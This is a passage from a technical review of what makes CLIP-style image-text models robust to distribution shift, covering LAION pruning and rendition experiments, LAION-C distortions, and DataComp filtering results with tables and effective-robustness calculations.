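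Multi-ID effective robustness also does not replace the older measure when all the models were trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues ranked their LAION models by both measures, using the LAION test as the single reference, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. τ was 0.65 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but −0.27 on ImageNet-Sketch and −0.49 on ImageNet-V2. They recommend using the two measures together.

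### Newer measures

Many later studies have kept a single reference. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all its CLIP models have higher effective robustness on natural shifts than standard ImageNet models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) uses overall accuracy on ImageNet images as the reference, and accuracy on subsets of those images, such as objects in unusual poses, as the accuracy under shift. Models trained on LAION were more robust to variations in shape, while models trained on OpenAI's private data were more robust to variations in pose and background. The objection applies less to this comparison than to one between models trained on web data and models trained on ImageNet, because both LAION and OpenAI's data come from the web.

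Class coverage can distort the older measure too. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), all the average effective robustness scores were negative because the reference dataset lacked some of the classes in the shifted tests. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) takes more care with the baseline. It fits the line to models trained from scratch on a chosen reference dataset and checks that the trend is linear in each experiment.

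Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, a different group from the one behind the two-reference measure, object that using several reference tests takes several evaluation runs. They keep ImageNet as the only reference but look at how serious a model's mistakes on it are. Mistaking an ostrich for a flamingo is a smaller error than mistaking it for a lion, because ostriches and flamingos are both birds. For a true class y and a wrong answer y′, they find the most specific category N that contains both and calculate

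distance = f(y) − f(N)

where f is higher for more specific categories. They average this distance over all of the model's mistakes. The idea is that a model which confuses ostriches with other long-legged birds has learned features that also appear in drawings, while one that confuses them with lions may be relying on the grass in the background.

They tested 36 ImageNet models and 39 image-text models together. The table gives the R² for predicting shifted accuracy from each measure.

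| Shifted test | ImageNet accuracy | Severity of ImageNet mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

A ResNet-50 classifier scores 73.3% on ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, while OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scores 57.9% and 56.2%. Ranking the two models by ImageNet accuracy therefore gives the wrong order for ImageNet-R. Ranking them by the severity of their mistakes gives the right order, since CLIP's mistakes are less severe, with an average distance of 6.33 against 6.54 for the classifier.

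The approach requires no knowledge of the training data, so it works for private models, but it fails on ImageNet-V2, where plain accuracy is a much better predictor. The correlations are also hard to interpret because they pool two very different model families. If image-text models as a group make milder mistakes and score higher on sketches, severity and sketch accuracy will correlate even if severity is of little use for predicting which of two image-text models is more robust. The measure is promising for predicting accuracy, but the pooled results don't show that it can be used to choose between two web sources.

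Other researchers predict accuracy on a shifted test without its labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same line, so researchers can estimate accuracy on unlabelled images to within a few percentage points. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) reports predicting robustness from statistics of a model's weights, with examples from text and protein models. The most informative statistic depends on the model's architecture and pretraining method, and its relation to robustness can reverse when the pretraining data is narrow, so these statistics are not yet suitable for comparing models with different data.

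Another option is to replace the shifted test with one less like the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that CLIP's good results on older tests may reflect a smaller gap between its training data and the test images. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures of other things. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION is about 70 from the new images and about 40 from ImageNet-C, an older set of blurred and noisy pictures. The new test comes closer to measuring generalisation beyond the training data, but its distortions are synthetic, so the results may not carry over to natural shifts.

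Someone choosing a dataset may find it simpler to skip a reference test and compare models trained with the same amount of compute. Nezhurina and colleagues do this with error curves, which protect against conclusions drawn from a few small models. The same approach could measure error on sketches or household objects. It requires open data and many training runs, but a builder with a fixed compute budget would learn which source gives the highest accuracy on the images that matter to them.

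## What a source contains: drawings and sketches in LAION

Models trained on LAION recognise far more sketches than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. One possible reason is that LAION contains so many sketches that the images in ImageNet-Sketch are familiar to these models. Another is that training on LAION's varied images helps a model recognise objects even in styles it has never seen. If the sketches explain the result, dataset builders should collect the kinds of pictures their model will be used on, but if the variety does, they should also collect other kinds. Comparing websites cannot settle this because they differ in many ways, so researchers have instead removed particular images from LAION and retrained CLIP on the rest.

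### Removing the images closest to the tests

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first measured how closely LAION-400M resembles the test sets. They ran every image through an existing CLIP model and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their vectors. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ordinary ImageNet test photographs, the shares were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

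CLIP's accuracy on a test image rose with the similarity of the closest training image. It was 35% for sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% for sketches with a near duplicate. An odd sketch may be hard to recognise for other reasons, however, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the close matches and trained again. They first dropped duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images and cost less than a point on ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

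1. Add ImageNet's training images to LAION, with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to that test image than this.
4. Train a new CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on the remaining data.

For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a heron has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION image with a higher similarity to the sketch is removed. The closest training image is then as far from each test image as the closest ImageNet image is.

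| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| All six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

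The sixth test, besides ImageNet and its four variants, is ImageNet-A. Pruning training images that closely resemble those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. On the accuracy line for ImageNet classifiers, the pruned model's 68.3% on ImageNet corresponds to roughly 14% on sketches. Near duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Closer matches in the training data cannot explain CLIP's higher accuracy on ObjectNet. LAION's closest matches to ObjectNet are about as similar as ImageNet's, so there was little to remove. A CLIP model trained only on the deduplicated LAION scored 44.8% on ObjectNet and 62.1% on ImageNet, while a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 36.6% and 77.2%.

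The procedure equalises only the distance to the closest image. After pruning, LAION still held 8.9 million images with more than 90% of the permitted similarity to some picture in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Pruning also left most sketches in place. It removed a sketch of a dog that closely matched a test sketch, for example, but other sketches of dogs and cats could stay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said that they were not measuring how CLIP performs on a style absent from its training data, since they had no reliable way of finding every sketch.

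They also removed the images least similar to the six tests. Training on the 100 million that remained gave an average accuracy of 50.7%, against 51.1% for the full 400 million. Much of LAION therefore contributes little to accuracy on these particular tests, but the method isn't a way to build a dataset, because it uses the test images to choose the training data. Removing the images similar to ImageNet's tests sometimes raised accuracy on two sets of pictures of digits, so those images are not better training data for every task.

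### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

Testing coverage properly requires removing a whole style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* did this a year later, with largely the same group and the same 200 million deduplicated images. One annotator sorted 19,000 of them by texture into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. Pictures that keep fine texture counted as natural, including photographs with a watermark or a fake background. Pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as most sketches and graphics, counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm counted as ambiguous. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93%.

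The group trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions. They set both so strictly that 98% of the images each one accepted in a validation set were correct. As a result, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that set. The group then applied them to all 200 million images. This put 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition, and left almost two-thirds of the data out of both.

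| Training set | Renditions, strict setting | Renditions, default setting |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, deduplicated | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION after pruning against all six tests | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The middle row changes how to interpret the earlier experiment, because about three-quarters of the clear renditions survived the pruning. The pruned model therefore still trained on some 12 million of them, while ImageNet contains about 5,000 by the same count.

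The test sets also contained some natural images. Among 1,000 hand-labelled pictures from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous, and ImageNet-Sketch had 49 natural images per thousand. The group therefore used the classifiers to make cleaned versions, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

### Training without renditions, and with some

The next step was to train CLIP on LAION-Natural and on random LAION samples of the same size, from 4 million to 57 million images. On the cleaned photograph tests, the models trained without renditions did at least as well as the others. On most of the rendition tests, they reached only about 40% of the others' accuracy. This ratio hardly changed with dataset size, so adding photographs looks like a poor way to close the gap.

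The group also trained models on mixtures of 57 million images, including the one described earlier, in which 13 million renditions replaced photographs. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, including sets from DomainNet, a benchmark of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

| Training data | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
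|---|---|---|---|---|
| No renditions | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On the cleaned tests, replacing 23% of the dataset with 13 million renditions raised scores on renditions by 23 points and lowered scores on photographs by less than one point. Another 3 million renditions added only 1.3 points. The random sample did nearly as well, though only between 8% and 14% of its images were clear renditions. It also contained many ambiguous images, which may have helped.

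On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, all the LAION models had similar effective robustness, whether or not their training data included renditions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained only on photographs had the least effective robustness, and their results were much closer to those of ImageNet classifiers. The renditions in LAION therefore explain much of its advantage on tests of renditions but none of its advantage on ObjectNet. This supports the earlier explanation of why the advantage on renditions disappears with a second reference test drawn from LAION.

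The group did not control which objects appear in each dataset. Some objects may be common in LAION-Rendition but rare in LAION-Natural, so part of the drop may come from missing objects rather than missing style. This effect is probably not large, because accuracy on the photograph tests did not fall.

### The best ratio, and how it fits with dilution

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* varies the share of renditions from none to all at smaller dataset sizes. It plots accuracy on photographs against accuracy on renditions and counts the point furthest from the origin as the best, which treats the two kinds of image as equally important. The paper reports the best ratio inconsistently. Its main text puts it between one rendition for every three photographs and equal numbers, while a figure caption puts it between equal numbers and three renditions for every photograph. Equal numbers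 fit both statements. The best range was the same at every size tested, but only 16 million renditions were available, too few to check this on large datasets.

In another experiment, the group added renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. What a model learns from photographs therefore helps it with renditions, but it needs some renditions in its training data to make use of this. Adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

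These gains are consistent with dilution, where no ratio of Flickr to Common Crawl data beat the better source. The accuracy lines behaved as before, and the mixtures' effective robustness lay between that of the two pure datasets. Mixing is still useful here because each source helps with a different kind of image. Training on renditions alone gives the best accuracy line on renditions, but training on photographs is much better for recognising photographs, so few people would want a model trained only on renditions. A mixture keeps nearly all the accuracy on photographs and gains most of the benefit of training on renditions.

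The effect of adding one kind of image also depends on how much of it the dataset already has. Most of the gain came from the first renditions added to a dataset that had none. Adding more drawings to a source like Shutterstock, which is already strong on sketches, would probably help much less.

### Controlling both style and object

LAION-Rendition lumps together paintings, clip art, sketches and everything else with simplified textures. Kempf and colleagues, whose results for sketches appeared earlier, separated these styles and also controlled which objects appeared in each. Their photographs came mainly from ImageNet-Captions and their other pictures from DomainNet, and they set aside 15 classes for testing, among them banana, lion, penguin and saxophone. For each style tested, they compared four designs:

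- **Photographs only.**
- **Style left out:** photographs and every other style, but nothing in the tested style.
- **Low diversity:** photographs, plus the tested style for the 330 classes not set aside.
- **High diversity:** the same as low diversity, plus all the other styles.

A further run added pictures of the 15 classes in the tested style to the high-diversity design. It serves as a ceiling.

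| Tested style | Photographs only | Style left out | Low diversity | High diversity | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 17.1% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 31.4% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 19.2% | 28.1% | 44.3% |

The gap between "photographs only" and the ceiling is what full coverage can add. With "style left out", the other styles closed a little over 40% of that gap for sketches and clip art, about 8% for doodles, and none for paintings. Variety helps mainly when the training data includes a related style. Sketches benefited most from clip art and paintings, and clip art benefited most from sketches. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures also improved on sketches, from 15.0% to 27.4%, so the benefit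 does not depend on captions.

Partial exposure did worse than none only in the low-diversity design, where models that had seen some classes in the tested style scored below models that had seen only photographs on every style except doodles. The gap was about three points for clip art and paintings but too small to mean much for sketches. The shortcut described earlier, in which models treat a style as evidence for certain classes, probably explains this. Using sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers helped here too, raising accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1%. The same remedy also helped ordinary classifiers, which had the same weakness.

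This problem may be much smaller in large web datasets. When Kempf and colleagues used CC-12M in place of ImageNet-Captions, partial exposure did slightly better than none, with 48.7% against 46.1% on clip art and 51.7% against 51.2% on sketches. They attribute this to the many sketches and clip-art images already in CC-12M. A model is less likely to link a style to particular classes when its training data includes most common objects in several styles.

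More variety can also lower performance. When the training data included sketches of the tested classes, photographs and sketches together gave 50.3% on sketches, and adding the other styles lowered this to 44.3%. The same happened with all five styles. The drop resembles dilution, because the datasets were the same size and the other styles replaced some of the sketches.

Doodles show how narrow the transfer can be. One high-diversity model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the 15 other classes. Kempf and colleagues first attributed this gap to the captions, half of which named the style. Removing the style from all captions brought the vectors of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but did not improve recognition of doodles from the 15 classes. They then found that doodles shared fewer of the neurons that contributed most to each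 answer with other styles. If a model handles doodles through largely separate neurons, what it learned about penguins from photographs will not help it recognise a doodle of one. This explanation fits the data, but Kempf and colleagues did not test it by changing the neurons.

### Coverage of styles and coverage of images

Removing 8 million close matches from LAION lowered accuracy on sketches by five points, while removing all renditions more than halved it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that these results are compatible because LAION without the close matches resembles their high-diversity design. In that design, a model trains on photographs of the tested objects and on other objects in the tested style, and has to combine the two. If they are right, a model needs examples of the style but not of each object drawn in it.

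On this account, coverage is the better explanation for robustness to sketches and other renditions, provided that coverage means having the same styles in the training data, not the test images themselves. Variety may still help somewhat, because clip art and paintings can partly substitute for sketches. But a model trained only on photographs improves little on renditions when it is trained on more photographs, however varied. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that CLIP, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, did worse on datasets that were further from ImageNet. This is weaker support for coverage, because most other explanations predict the same result.

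Coverage explains robustness on ObjectNet less well. LAION has no closer matches to ObjectNet than ImageNet does, and removing renditions did not change the models' effective robustness on it. That robustness may come from the greater variety of LAION's photographs, which were not selected for typical views as ImageNet's were by its annotators. None of these experiments directly manipulated the variety of the photographs.

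### LAION-C: distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Another way to separate the two explanations is to test models on images that no web source covers. Li and colleagues built LAION-C for this purpose, because it is easy to find pictures in LAION with the same kinds of blur, noise, weather effects and compression artefacts as the older ImageNet-C.

The six distortions in LAION-C are much stranger. They rebuild a photograph from other pictures, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it in bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches from other photographs, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each comes in five strengths, and at the hardest, either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw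 each image for 2.5 seconds.

| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-L, pretrained on OpenAI's CLIP data | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| Best person | – | 55.2% |
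| Average person | – | 47.0% |

The best models outperform the best person on distortions they have probably never seen, so coverage in the training data cannot easily explain their advantage. Some of this skill comes from cues that people don't use. At the highest strength, the patches hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly, apparently from the visible background. The models' mistakes also overlap only modestly with people's.

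Training on the distortions helped far more than any general skill. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H model on distorted ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, which shows that the distorted images still contained the information needed to recognise the objects.

It is hard to tell from LAION-C which source is better to train on, because the models differ in size, architecture and training method as well as data. All the image-text models in the table had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two ViT-B models come closest to a fair comparison, since their ImageNet accuracy is nearly equal. The one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 10.7 points higher on LAION-C than the one pretrained on LAION. It also divides images into smaller patches, which may account for some of the difference, but pretraining on the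 web does not guarantee better results on unfamiliar distortions.

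## DataComp: filtering one web pool under a fixed budget

Comparisons between published models rarely isolate the effect of training data, because the models also differ in size, code and length of training. Gadre and colleagues designed the DataComp benchmark so that only the data varies. Entrants supply a training set, fixed code trains a CLIP model on it, and 38 tests measure the result. In the main competition, entrants all choose which image-text pairs to keep from the same pool of web data. The best of Gadre and colleagues' own filters raised accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% on ImageNet and from 61.2% to 67.9% on the shifted sets. The accuracy line would predict nearly all of the gain on the shifted sets from the gain on ImageNet.

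### CommonPool and the removal of test images

The shared pool, CommonPool, comes from the Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, which contained about 88 billion distinct pairs of image URL and alt-text. Gadre and colleagues tried to download 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Removing sexual, threatening and other unsafe content left 13.6 billion pairs, and then removing near-duplicates of test images left 13.1 billion. CommonPool is a random sample of 12.8 billion of these.

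Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that about 3% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M. To remove such copies of test images from CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues used a network built to recognise copies even after cropping, recompression or colour changes. On a benchmark for this task, it found 80% of the true copies, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. At the same level of precision, CLIP's image vectors found only 2% of the copies. Some test images have probably stayed in the pool, but far fewer than in an unchecked crawl. Other sketches also remain, so a model trained on CommonPool can still learn the style.

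Gadre and colleagues published CommonPool as a list of web addresses, and some of the images have since disappeared. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) could download only 119 million of the 128 million pairs in one of the smaller pools. Retraining on other researchers' published selections then gave accuracies that differed from the originals by up to one percentage point. Small differences between filters tested in different years may therefore come from missing images.

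### Four scales with fixed training

| Scale | Pairs in the pool | Samples seen in training | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | ViT-B/32 |
| Medium | 128 million | 128 million | ViT-B/32 |
| Large | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 |
| Extra large | 12.8 billion | 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 |

Each smaller pool is a random subset of the next larger one. A training run takes four hours on one GPU at the small scale and 81 hours on 512 GPUs at the extra-large scale.

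The rules fix the size of the pool and the number of samples seen in training, but entrants choose how much of the pool to keep. A model trained on the whole pool sees each pair once. If an entrant keeps a quarter of the pool, the model sees each remaining pair four times. Every filter therefore gives up variety for quality, and the benchmark measures whether the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety.

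The 38 tests include ImageNet, the six shifted sets described earlier, and sets of satellite photographs, traffic signs and tissue samples, as well as matching captions to images. Every model scored close to chance on five of the tests. Entrants may not use any test images to choose their data, but they may use a test's class names and its separate training images. They can therefore design filters that target ImageNet directly, as Gadre and colleagues did with two of theirs.

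### The filters

The simplest filter keeps a pair if a language detector classifies the caption as English, the caption has more than two words and more than five characters, the image's shorter side is over 200 pixels, and the longer side is less than three times the shorter. About 23% of the pool passes.

CLIP-score filtering keeps the pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Gadre and colleagues computed the scores with two of OpenAI's models, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, and tried a range of thresholds. Keeping the top 30% by ViT-L/14 score means a minimum score of 0.243. They also copied the filter behind LAION-2B, a dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, which requires an English caption and a ViT-B/32 score above 0.28. The score requirement alone would keep about 30% of the pool, and adding the language requirement reduces this to 10%.

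Caption matching keeps image-text pairs whose English captions mention an ImageNet class. It looks up each word's most likely meaning in WordNet, the dictionary database that supplies ImageNet's class names, and checks whether that meaning is on the class list. The lookup sometimes picks the wrong meaning. The filter keeps a quarter of the pool when it uses the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k, but only 3% when it uses the usual 1,000.

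The image-cluster filter looks for pictures that resemble ImageNet's:

1. Drop pairs whose captions are very short or not in English.
2. Turn every remaining image into a vector with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model.
3. Group the vectors into 100,000 clusters of similar images.
4. For each ImageNet training image, find the cluster whose centre is closest.
5. Keep all the images in any cluster that was closest to at least one ImageNet image.

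For example, the closest cluster to an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich might be one of large birds, and the filter would keep every web picture in that cluster. A cluster of payment icons would probably not be the closest match for any ImageNet photograph, so the filter would remove all of it. About 23% of the pool remains after filtering.

The best filter combines two of these, keeping a pair only if its image passes the cluster filter and its ViT-L/14 score is in the top 30%. The cluster filter removes a payment icon even if its caption describes it well enough to pass the score cutoff, and the score cutoff probably removes a picture of a bird with a meaningless caption, which the cluster filter would keep. Together they keep 11% of the pool. At the extra-large scale, this leaves 1.4 billion pairs, which form the DataComp-1B dataset.

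### Random subsets and CLIP-score subsets

Any filter makes the dataset smaller, so Gadre and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the pool. The table compares the random subsets with subsets chosen by ViT-L/14 score at the large scale. Each model was trained on 1.28 billion samples, counting repeats.

| Share of pool kept | Random, ImageNet | Random, shifted sets | CLIP score, ImageNet | CLIP score, shifted sets |
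|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5% | 11.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 42.6% | 35.0% | 52.8% | 44.4% |
| 20% | – | – | 57.0% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 44.7% | 37.3% | – | – |
| 30% | – | – | 57.8% | 47.4% |
| 40% | – | – | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 37.7% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| 75% | 45.6% | 37.9% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.9% | 37.8% | 45.9% | 37.8% |

Among the random subsets, larger ones give better accuracy, but the gains are small beyond a quarter of the pool. Four passes over a random quarter give ImageNet accuracy 1.2 points lower than one pass over the whole pool, and ten passes over a random tenth give accuracy 3.3 points lower. Accuracy collapses only at 1%, where the model trains on each pair a hundred times. Discarding most of a web pool at random therefore does little harm at this scale, so even a moderately good filter can improve on training with the whole pool.

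CLIP-score filtering works best when it keeps around 30% of the pool. A stricter threshold gives better-matched pairs but fewer of them, and below 30% the loss of variety seems to outweigh the better captions. When both methods keep 10% of the pool, the CLIP-score subset scores 10.2 points higher on ImageNet and 9.4 points higher on the shifted sets, so dataset size cannot explain the difference.

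Part of the gain comes from removing captions that don't describe the picture, such as "IMG_2187.jpg" on a photograph of a bicycle. Part may also come from favoring English, because high-scoring pairs are more often in English and the tests use English class names. Keeping only English captions, with no other filter, raised ImageNet accuracy at the large scale from 45.9% to 50.0%.

The figure of 30% depends on how long the model trains. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) used DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs but varied the number of samples seen. With 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% gave the best average over 18 tests. With 640 million, keeping the top 40% did best among the shares tried. At 128 million samples, training on data selected by a copy of LAION's filter scored 7.5 points higher than training on unfiltered data, but it fell behind after about 450 million,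 when the model had seen each pair the filter kept more than 30 times.

Gadre and colleagues also found that filtering helped less when they trained for longer. With ten times more training on the medium pool, the ImageNet lead of a 30% CLIP-score subset shrank from 10.9 points to 6.6. On the small pool, the model trained on everything overtook the one trained on the top 30% by ViT-L/14 score. A dataset builder should therefore choose the filtering threshold to suit the length of the planned training run.

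### Accuracy with each filter

| Filter | Share kept | ImageNet, large | Shifted sets, large | ImageNet, extra large | Shifted sets, extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.9% | 37.8% | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Language and size rules | 23% | 51.6% | 42.3% | – | – |
| Caption match, ImageNet-21k | 25% | 56.1% | 46.5% | – | – |
| Image clusters | 23% | 57.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| LAION-2B's filter | 10% | 55.3% | 45.3% | 75.5% | 63.7% |
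| CLIP score, top 30% | 30% | 57.8% | 47.4% | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| Image clusters and CLIP score | 11% | 63.1% | 50.8% | 79.2% | 67.9% |

Every filter here beat no filtering on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and the combined filter was best on both. At the large scale, it kept about a tenth of the pool, and the model trained on that data scored 20.5 points higher on ImageNet and 15.8 points higher on the shifted sets than a model trained on a random tenth.

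The combined filter adds 17.2 points on ImageNet at the large scale but only 6.9 at the extra-large scale. The gain is smaller partly because there is less room for improvement above 72%, but it also falls by almost half when measured in logits.

DataComp-1B outperforms older datasets on ImageNet. With the same encoder and number of samples, a model trained on LAION-2B reached 73.1% and OpenAI's original model 75.5%. A much larger model trained on LAION-2B with about nine times the compute reached only 78.5%. The difference comes more from the filter than from the pool. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION-2B's filter to CommonPool, the resulting model reached 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from LAION-2B itself.

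The DataComp-1B model saw each pair about nine times, and this repetition seems to have hurt its performance only a little. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted a curve to training runs of at most 3 billion samples, with little or no repetition. For a model of this size trained on 12.8 billion samples, the curve predicts 79.6%, only slightly more than the measured 79.2%.

At the small scale, the combined filter left only 1.4 million pairs, and the model trained on them scored 3.9% on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for filtering by CLIP score alone. Filters still rank similarly across scales, with rank correlations on ImageNet between 0.81 and 0.90. Researchers continue to use the small scale because its runs take so little compute. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent ten attempts at designing a filter for it. The agent's best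 filters had a higher average score across the 38 tests than keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score. But small-scale runs reach only around 5% accuracy on ImageNet, so they are of little use for measuring robustness.

### Whether filtering moves models off the accuracy line

A filter could raise accuracy on shifted data by producing a better classifier, or could also raise the accuracy line. Gadre and colleagues did not report effective robustness for each filter, but we can estimate it from their published accuracies.

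The simplest calculation uses the two largest unfiltered runs, which scored 45.9% and 72.3% on ImageNet and 37.8% and 61.2% on the shifted sets. On the logit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.36. At 79.2% on ImageNet, it predicts

expit(0.85 × logit(0.792) − 0.36) ≈ 68.5%

The DataComp-1B model scored 67.9%, which is 0.6 points lower. The difference is −0.8 points for LAION-2B's filter and +0.1 for the top 30% by ViT-L/14 score. The filters raised shifted accuracy by up to 6.7 points but, by this measure, barely raised effective robustness.

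A line always fits two points perfectly, and these two come from different encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which may well have an effect of their own. A ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B scored 73.5% on ImageNet and 60.8% on the shifted sets. The ViT-L/14 trained on unfiltered data scored slightly higher on the shifted sets despite its lower ImageNet accuracy.

The random subsets allow a check with a fixed encoder. At the large scale, the models trained on the unfiltered pool and on the five random subsets all used ViT-B/16 and processed the same number of samples. A line fitted to these six models has a slope of 0.90 and passes within 0.3 points of each. The next table compares the filtered models with this line.

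| Filter, large scale | Shifted sets | Predicted from random subsets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and size rules | 42.3% | 43.0% | −0.7 |
| Caption match, ImageNet-21k | 46.5% | 47.0% | −0.5 |
| Caption match, ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 35.5% | 34.7% | +0.8 |
| LAION-2B's filter | 45.3% | 46.3% | −1.0 |
| CLIP score from ViT-L/14, top 30% | 47.4% | 48.6% | −1.2 |
| CLIP score from ViT-B/32, top 30% | 46.6% | 48.6% | −2.0 |
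| Image clusters, ImageNet-21k | 43.3% | 44.0% | −0.7 |
| Image clusters, ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 45.4% | 48.1% | −2.7 |
| Image clusters and CLIP score | 50.8% | 53.6% | −2.8 |

Only one filter is above the line, and its ImageNet accuracy was 41.9%, lower than with no filtering. The others are half a point to three points below the line. Most of these are compared with an extrapolation well past the random runs, none of which exceeded 45.9% on ImageNet, so a slight bend in the line could account for a point or two. The shifted average also includes ImageNet-A, which does not follow the usual trend. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that filtering makes models less robust, but they show no sign that it makes them more robust.

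Using this slope of 0.90 at the extra-large scale changes little. A line with that slope through the unfiltered ViT-L/14 run predicts 68.9% for the DataComp-1B model, one percentage point above its actual score.

Gadre and colleagues' plot is consistent with these calculations. Their models, whichever filter was used, follow a single trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets, and this trend is clearly above that of classifiers trained on ImageNet. The gap between the two trends is far larger than any difference between filters. *Interpreting CLIP* fits a line relating ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet to their average accuracy on five shifted sets. For a classifier with 79% on ImageNet, the line predicts about 38% on the shifted sets, whereas the DataComp-1B model scored 76%. Most of this advantage comes from training on image-text pairs from the web, and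 very little comes from the choice of filter.

In the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, filtering raises the line only if the filtering model is already on a higher one. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the filtering model behind the best scores, reached 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the shifted sets. The line through the two unfiltered runs predicts 64.5% on the shifted sets for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the filtering model has almost no advantage to pass on.

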